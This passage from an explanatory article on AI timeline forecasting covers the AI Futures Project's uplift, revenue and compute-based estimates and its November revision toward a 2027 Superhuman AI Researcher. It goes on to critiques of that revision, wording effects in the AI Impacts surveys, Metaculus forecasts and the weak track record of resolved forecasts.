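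This method's weakness is its starting point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026, which would cut the wait to 13 months. METR's second trial with developers suggested an uplift of at most about 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months. The growth rate is also uncertain. Staff surveys at Anthropic implied that the gain was doubling every two months, but Kokotajlo chose five months after allowing for an unusually strong model and for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

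The project relates the leading developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. A forecaster guesses how much the company will be earning when it has an Automated Coder, and the model calculates the corresponding capability and effective compute. Linking revenue to capability instead of the calendar lets the forecast date change if chip supplies slow down or AI speeds up research. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, which the relationship doesn't account for.

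Each forecaster chooses their own weights for combining the three methods. The project gave uplift the most weight because its target is easiest to define, although time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is also well measured, but it reflects AI's coding ability less directly.

Adding the new indicators made the dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement was weak evidence, because all three methods relied on the same projection of effective compute and the same people chose their parameters. Those people acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

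### The November revision

METR's findings at Anthropic soon contradicted the August model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026. They could not determine why the model had been so far off.

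Their main target was now a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers. This is harder to achieve than an Automated Coder, because it also requires research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
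| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

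None of the four extrapolations in the table uses METR's time horizon. They rely mostly on information from inside Anthropic, so the forecast is closer to its target than before but harder for outsiders to check. The forecast also depends heavily on METR's estimate that overall progress had doubled. METR would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 instead of 2, and that would have challenged the August model much less.

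Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings show that AI is speeding up AI research but provide no evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher could quickly become better than experts at everything else. Gaining that expertise might require data from fields outside AI. He also suspects that extra compute for experiments explains some of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He agrees that forecast dates should move earlier, but thinks some people are overreacting to evidence they should already have taken into account.

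The project also scores its original scenario, *AI 2027*. By August, it judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Revenue was ahead, AI research uplift was well behind, and the scenario's merger of China's leading AI projects had not happened. Averaging such different quantities requires judgment, but a scenario with so many dated details is much easier to check than a single date for AGI.

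### Two questions, 69 years apart

The event being forecast can matter more than the indicator used to forecast it. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation as the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Neither definition requires anyone to deploy the machines, although Sarma and colleagues interpret the date for full automation, 69 years after the other, as when the machines will be put to work. Since an occupation consists of tasks, full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

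Much of the gap must therefore come from how people respond to the wording. They may think of surgeons and teachers when asked about occupations, and of separate pieces of work when asked about tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast also moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence, from 2060 to 2047, and 48 years earlier for full automation, from 2164 to 2116. Even with a single definition, people answer differently when asked for the year in which AI will have a given chance of success than when asked for the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate such effects at 10 to 15 years.

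Prediction platforms have to choose targets that someone can verify, which tends to make the targets easier to reach. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI at about 2070; by early 2026, it had moved to 2033. The site's criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions, so the 14-year gap between its date and the survey's 2047 does not simply reflect greater optimism.

### How much the record can show

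Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Todd's comparison covers only a few questions, and he chose which ones to discuss. Nearly all of them concern the same 18 months, when AI progress was unusually fast. A forecaster who always predicted rapid progress would have done well in that period but would do badly during a slowdown.

The errors are also correlated because forecasters use the same data from METR and Epoch AI, read one another's work and often change their minds after the same model release. Most of them underestimated gains in mathematics, programming and time horizons in the same year, largely because they made the same mistake of expecting progress to return to its earlier pace. Counting each missed benchmark as a separate failure therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

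Company spending is no more independent, because the firms that invest the most also tend to predict the earliest dates for transformative AI, and their predictions help to justify the investment. Sarma and colleagues add that a company may spend heavily because it fears a rival will develop transformative AI first, even if it has not concluded that the technology is near.

No current forecast of transformative AI has come due, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to such long-term forecasts. In one tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured discussion. Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasts of intermediate milestones, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. These forecasts could be checked sooner, but they would test only the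 early steps of a forecast that ends in a transformed economy.
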